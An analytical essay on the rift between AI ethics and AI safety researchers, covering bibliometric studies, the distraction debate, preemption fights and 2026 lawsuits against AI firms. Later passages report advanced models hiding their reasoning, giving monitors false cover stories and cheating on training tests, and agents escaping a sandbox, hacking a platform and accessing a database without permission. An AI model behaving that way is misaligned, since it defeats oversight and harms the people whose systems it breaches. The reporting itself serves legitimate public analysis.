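The January essay goes too far when it calls everything else meaningless. A disabled woman who gets help out of bed this year is better off whether or not humanity survives the next decade. Where an extra dollar should go also depends on what it can achieve, not only on the size of the danger. A legal aid lawyer who knows Medicaid may do more good by restoring someone's care than by taking up AI safety research. Other safety advocates have been more careful. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said it would be reckless to prioritize only present harms or to ignore them, according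 to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

### Joining the two

Loi and colleagues think that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as longtermist methods dominate. Some organizations have found common ground anyway. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. Endorsing a declaration requires little of an organization, though, and does not oblige it to work with the other endorsers afterwards.

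Two studies have tried to measure how far apart researchers in the two communities are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers and laboratories. They asked how much each paper engages with the other field's positions, and how far it integrates the two fields' concerns. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored both on a scale from 1 to 4. Scores of 3 or 4 counted as high, which gives four modes:

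| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. In compartmentalized coexistence, each community acknowledges the other but pursues its own agenda. Critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor, means working on shared problems while being open about remaining disagreements. Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent of the 3,536 papers whose full text they could obtain. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from AI ethics.

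Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but their scores cannot detect a refusal. A paper on how robots cope with noisy data gets the same low scores as one whose author despises the other field. Most papers in any two neighboring specialties would probably fall into the same category, and the study does not compare other pairs of fields. The 95.4 percent figure is therefore poor evidence of hostility. If anything, it suggests that the public quarrel takes up very little of the research, although the study leaves out social media and the online forums where much of the arguing happens.

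The small counts are also sensitive to classification errors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's decisions themselves, covering all 172 papers it had first placed outside disengagement but only 100 of those it called disengaged. They agreed with the model only moderately until they had read its reasons and revised some of their own scores. If the model was wrong about 1 percent of all the papers it called disengaged, it missed about 34 papers, more than the total for radical confrontation.

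Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords. This let in many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove them, which left 6,442. Two people who checked 120 of the model's decisions agreed with it more than 90 percent of the time. Roytburg and Miller then used the keywords to label each paper as safety, ethics or mixed, and labeled each author based on their papers.

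They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one community, where random mixing between two groups of similar size would give about half. The real divide is probably smaller than that suggests. Each paper helps to label all its co-authors, so the method itself makes collaborators look alike. Just over half of the authors in the network are mixed, and the calculation seems to leave them out or assign them to one side, since the published percentages fit together exactly if every collaboration is between people labeled either safety or ethics. The keywords are also debatable. "Explainability" counts as a safety term, for example, although explaining automated decisions is also a central concern of AI ethics.

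The abstract also says that 5 percent of papers are responsible for more than 85 percent of the connections between the communities, but the underlying table covers authors. In that table, the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few prolific people connect the whole network, and the divide between safety and ethics adds very little to this concentration. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher were even slightly more likely to be within five steps of each other (16.9 percent) than two ethics researchers were (15 percent).

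Problems that both communities have reason to solve are enough to justify cooperation, whether or not the two are deeply divided. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest several, including what tests of AI systems really prove and how a safeguard against one harm can cause another. For instance, filters that reduce toxic language can make a model biased against marginalized groups. They also suggest work on independent audits and incident reporting, topics that appear much more often in the bridging papers from AI safety than in those from AI ethics.

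### Where TechTonic Justice stands

On Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scheme, TechTonic Justice looks closer to disengagement than to confrontation. It contrasts present harm with an "imagined future," but in its publications it argues mostly with governors, agencies, software vendors and employers, and rarely addresses AI safety researchers. De Liban directs even his claim that AI is an illegitimate way to make key life decisions at the people who use it on the poor. This classification is an inference from the organization's writings, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh designed their categories for research papers. It does not establish what De Liban thinks about extinction, and neither does his contribution to *Artificial Power*, for the reasons given earlier. The Medicaid work of Upturn and the National Health Law Program implies no position on extinction.

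The distance may exist simply because the two sides work on different problems. The formula that cut Tammy Dobbs's hours could not have escaped human control, and research on controlling superintelligence would not have restored those hours. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the lack of recourse against automated decisions, De Liban's central complaint, among the concerns that belong almost entirely to AI ethics.

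The AI ethics and AI safety communities could plausibly agree on audits. TechTonic Justice already wants nonprofits and agencies to check a system's criteria. Some safety researchers similarly want AI companies to let outsiders inspect the most powerful models. A law that gave independent auditors access could serve both groups, but only if it covered simple scoring formulas as well as the most advanced AI.

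## What the evidence says on the main points of disagreement

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

The distraction claim is that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention, money or legislation away from present harms. It became common in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT prompted many public warnings about extinction. That June the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today," in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. In October the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini warned that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones would divert resources and lawmakers' attention. Some safety advocates gave the critics reason to worry. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said in 2023 that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva 2026, *Whose Safety?*).

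The best evidence on whether talk of existential risk distracts from immediate harms is about newspaper readers, and the claim could be false of them but still true of legislatures. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the UK and the rest in the US. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

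The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (5-point scale) | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (5-point scale) | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
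| Likelihood of immediate harm (10-point scale) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (10-point scale) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Only the last row offers any support for the distraction claim. The drop in Study 2 just missed statistical significance after the correction (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Based on the p-value that Hoes and Gilardi report, the Study 3 result is hard to reconcile with a true drop of more than about 0.2 points. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

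The experiments tested the effect of reading five headlines once, though, not years of news coverage. More importantly, survey respondents can rate both dangers highly, while a foundation with a fixed budget or a senator with one bill to push has to choose between them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question.

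Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. But the conferences as a whole almost tripled in size over those years, and by Silva's counts the specialist ethics conferences grew from 138 papers to 459, a slightly larger share of the total than before. Safety research has outgrown ethics research without visibly shrinking it, although ethics research might have grown even faster without the competition.

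Silva also found that 11 percent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Much of that gap follows from the definitions, since Silva told the models to classify a paper as ethics if it was mainly about harm to people and groups. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish are a better sign of displacement. These frameworks commit companies to act when a model reaches certain dangerous abilities, but Silva notes that most, except Nvidia's and Cohere's, have no trigger for racial discrimination.

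Funding is harder to compare. In November 2023, when warnings about extinction were already widespread, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. On the safety side, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that one nonprofit, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant. It puts the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year, dependent on two stock market listings. If only a tenth of that arrived, one year's funding would be about twenty times the foundations' whole pledge.

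Safety is not necessarily taking money from ethics. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of major safety donors depend heavily on the value of AI companies. If so, much of the safety funding is new money that would probably never have paid for Medicaid lawyers. It could still affect what gets attention, by drawing young researchers to one field or influencing politicians. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported in October that safety donors were spending on US elections.

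The record on law is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, which counts against the distraction claim. But a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit were about subjects connected with catastrophe. A proper test would follow funders and legislatures over several years and compare those that took up catastrophic risk with similar ones that did not. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study of the two fields, and the figures above are too patchy to replace such a test. For now, the distraction claim looks doubtful for the public and unproven for institutions.

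### One problem or two

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the two communities should not be separate fields. They define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on both biased benefits software and runaway models. They contrast this definition, which they call the Safety Conception, with the Catastrophic Conception, which many safety researchers follow in practice and which covers only, or mainly, catastrophic harm from future systems. They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of engineering, because that would exclude philosophy and much work on policy.

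The choice of definition affects who gets money and who gets consulted. Under the Catastrophic Conception, a project on present harms ranks below work on catastrophe however much good it would do, and governments that want advice on AI safety have no reason to consult a specialist in benefits software. Under the Safety Conception, all projects compete on how much harm they are likely to prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want AI companies to merge their ethics and safety teams. They answer the worry that catastrophe would lose its priority by saying that work on extinction would still come first if it prevents the most harm, though they suspect that it does not.

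That reply is fair, but the ranking would then depend on whether funders accept estimates like Hubinger's 10 percent. The better argument for merging the fields is that the same fault can cause both kinds of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text the models learned from.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety still leaves out part of what TechTonic Justice wants. It largely excludes questions of power, legitimacy and justice, along with some work on helping people challenge automated decisions, because the aim of such work is not to reduce harm. For example, Nicholas Bessey's lawyers argue that Nebraska had to disclose its criteria whether or not it scored him correctly, which is arguably not a safety claim under this definition.

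A benefits algorithm that nobody can contest does resemble a powerful model that nobody can check. Arkansas officials could not explain their formula, just as AI developers cannot fully explain their models. Human review can be a formality in both cases, as when a nurse reads out the computer's answer or an engineer approves work too difficult to follow. The people harmed may struggle to find anyone who accepts responsibility. Roytburg and Miller see the same overlap in research, where the ethics field's work on accountability and the safety field's work on overseeing advanced systems both concern how people can reliably supervise complex systems.

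Unlike a large neural network, the Arkansas formula was simple enough for an expert to work through by hand. It also could not behave differently when someone was watching. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that researchers say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give human monitors a false "cover story."

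The causes differ too. Apart from the coding errors, the Arkansas formula did what the state had set it up to do, so the remedy was to make the state change course. The developer of an advanced model may want the right behavior and fail to get it. A court can order an agency to publish its rules, but it can't supply the methods engineers need to interpret a neural network. Both problems require better oversight, and researchers could test this overlap by checking whether an audit method designed for one kind of system finds faults in the other.

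*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can worsen other threats to humanity. AlgorithmWatch makes a similar argument about damage to democracy. The paper proposes mechanisms but leaves estimates of their size to later research. Its argument may persuade safety funders to care about present harms, but nobody has shown that Medicaid cuts make extinction more likely, and people who lose their home care should not have to prove that link for funders to care about them.

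### Injuries, tests and forecasts

TechTonic Justice can name people whom automated decisions have hurt. Safety researchers have had to rely more on model tests and forecasts, which made it easier in 2025 to treat advanced AI as hype. AI Now's remark about "shallowness" and De Liban's about missing scientific advances both date from that year. An Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, as Mills notes.

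A model's safety depends on whether people can control it, not on how good it is at mathematics, and the evidence on control has changed as well. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against the leading AI companies in November, lists recent incidents, mostly from news reports. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI found out days later. Other agents got into an Australian government health database without permission and sent the Philadelphia police a false report.

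After incidents like these, loss of control is no longer only part of an "imagined future." But the incidents fall far short of extinction, and the case that AI could cause extinction depends on argument and forecasts. The plaintiffs rely partly on company leaders' own predictions, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly." That phrase includes outcomes well short of extinction, and the estimate, like Hubinger's, is a personal judgment.

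Mills cites more than two dozen sources inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and said that many employees no longer believe they can be released safely. One reason is that reinforcement learning, which is used to train the models, rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety rules. Another is that a model's written reasoning, which developers used to read for signs of trouble, is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

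These sources have seen things outsiders have not, and their account fits the public incidents. But Mills does not name them or publish any test results, and they disagree about whether the problem can be fixed. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies that its models are hard to control. OpenAI says new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic says keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe." On balance, the report makes it harder to dismiss the safety community's fears as marketing, but it does not establish how likely a catastrophe is.

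Michigan's wrongful rejection of Marie Noon is still a real harm, even as AI models get better at mathematics. Those improvements do not fix benefits software, and a state can keep cutting people off with a simple formula.

Both sides also lack data on how often the harms they describe occur. Nobody knows what share of automated benefit decisions are wrong. The plaintiffs in California cite thousands of incidents that companies were investigating, but not how many times agents ran without trouble. States could estimate the error rate for benefit decisions by having independent assessors redo a random sample of them. Estimating the incident rate for agents would require outside investigators with access to unreleased models and complete incident records. The probability of extinction can't be estimated by sampling.

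### Whether the remedies conflict

The AI ethics community tends to favor bans on particular uses of AI and rights that individuals can enforce, such as the right to a proper explanation and a fair appeal. Many safety advocates want limits on the development of the most advanced systems. These remedies barely overlap. A ban on training larger models would leave Nebraska's scoring formula in place, and a right to contest a cut in home care would not slow OpenAI down. They can still conflict if politicians trade one for the other.

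Such a trade is most likely in the fight over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were trying again to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC opposed each step, arguing that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

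Colorado's 2024 act covered AI used in decisions about matters like jobs and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notice, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements." This was a serious loss for people who work on present harms. The lawsuits behind it came from opponents of state regulation rather than from safety campaigners, although Musk has also warned that AI could cause "civilization destruction." His case fits AI Now's suspicions about executives better than the idea that the safety community is to blame.

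In June 2026 a bipartisan draft bill proposed almost exactly the exchange that ethics advocates fear. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to freeze state laws on AI development for three years in return for audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group also complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). So at least some of the safety community did not think the exchange was a good one, even for safety.

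The same two representatives sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which Broadband Breakfast describes as narrower than the administration's actions. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still make rules for organizations that use AI and for their own purchases of it. Most of what TechTonic Justice campaigns for would probably remain possible, because it mainly targets the agencies and companies that use the software. The state laws most at risk are the ones safety advocates tend to want. But if courts read "developer" broadly enough to include a benefits contractor like Deloitte, a state might be unable to impose new audit requirements on it.

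In November Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. None of the administration's actions is a statute, and in January the question of preemption will go before a House with a Democratic majority.

Groups that oppose the same bill for different reasons are only weakly allied. The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a slightly stronger alliance. It has more than 50 member organizations, its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and it wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair." The groups behind the November lawsuit have made a firmer commitment, because they are working together on one case.

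The consumer group Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems, and they ask the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026). The practices they call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). By November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

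The suit bears on the claim that executives talk about extinction to impress investors, because such talk has also given their opponents evidence. The plaintiffs quote Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman at length. They also cite Anthropic's statement, in the papers for its stock market listing, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such papers, so the statement is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, but it also seems unlikely to have been written as marketing.

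Swenson reported that the plaintiffs told the court the threat had forced them to divert resources from other planned work. This is a small version of the distraction claim, made by people who take the catastrophe seriously. They had a reason to make it, since California's law requires plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property.

State governments are also addressing present and future harms together. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that ChatGPT gave children guidance on self-harm and supplied information to school shooters. In September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October over similar harm to users. They want financial penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit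 With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

The present harms in the states' cases are injuries to chatbot users, and the companies accused of causing them also build frontier models, so it is easy to seek both remedies from one defendant. A person who has lost Medicaid because of a scoring formula needs an order against a state agency instead. TechTonic Justice, EPIC and AI Now are not among the plaintiffs in the nonprofits' suit. It may become clearer in the next Congress whether they and the safety groups can protect each other's laws, if the sponsors of a federal bill need to give up either state rules on how agencies use AI or new duties for AI developers.
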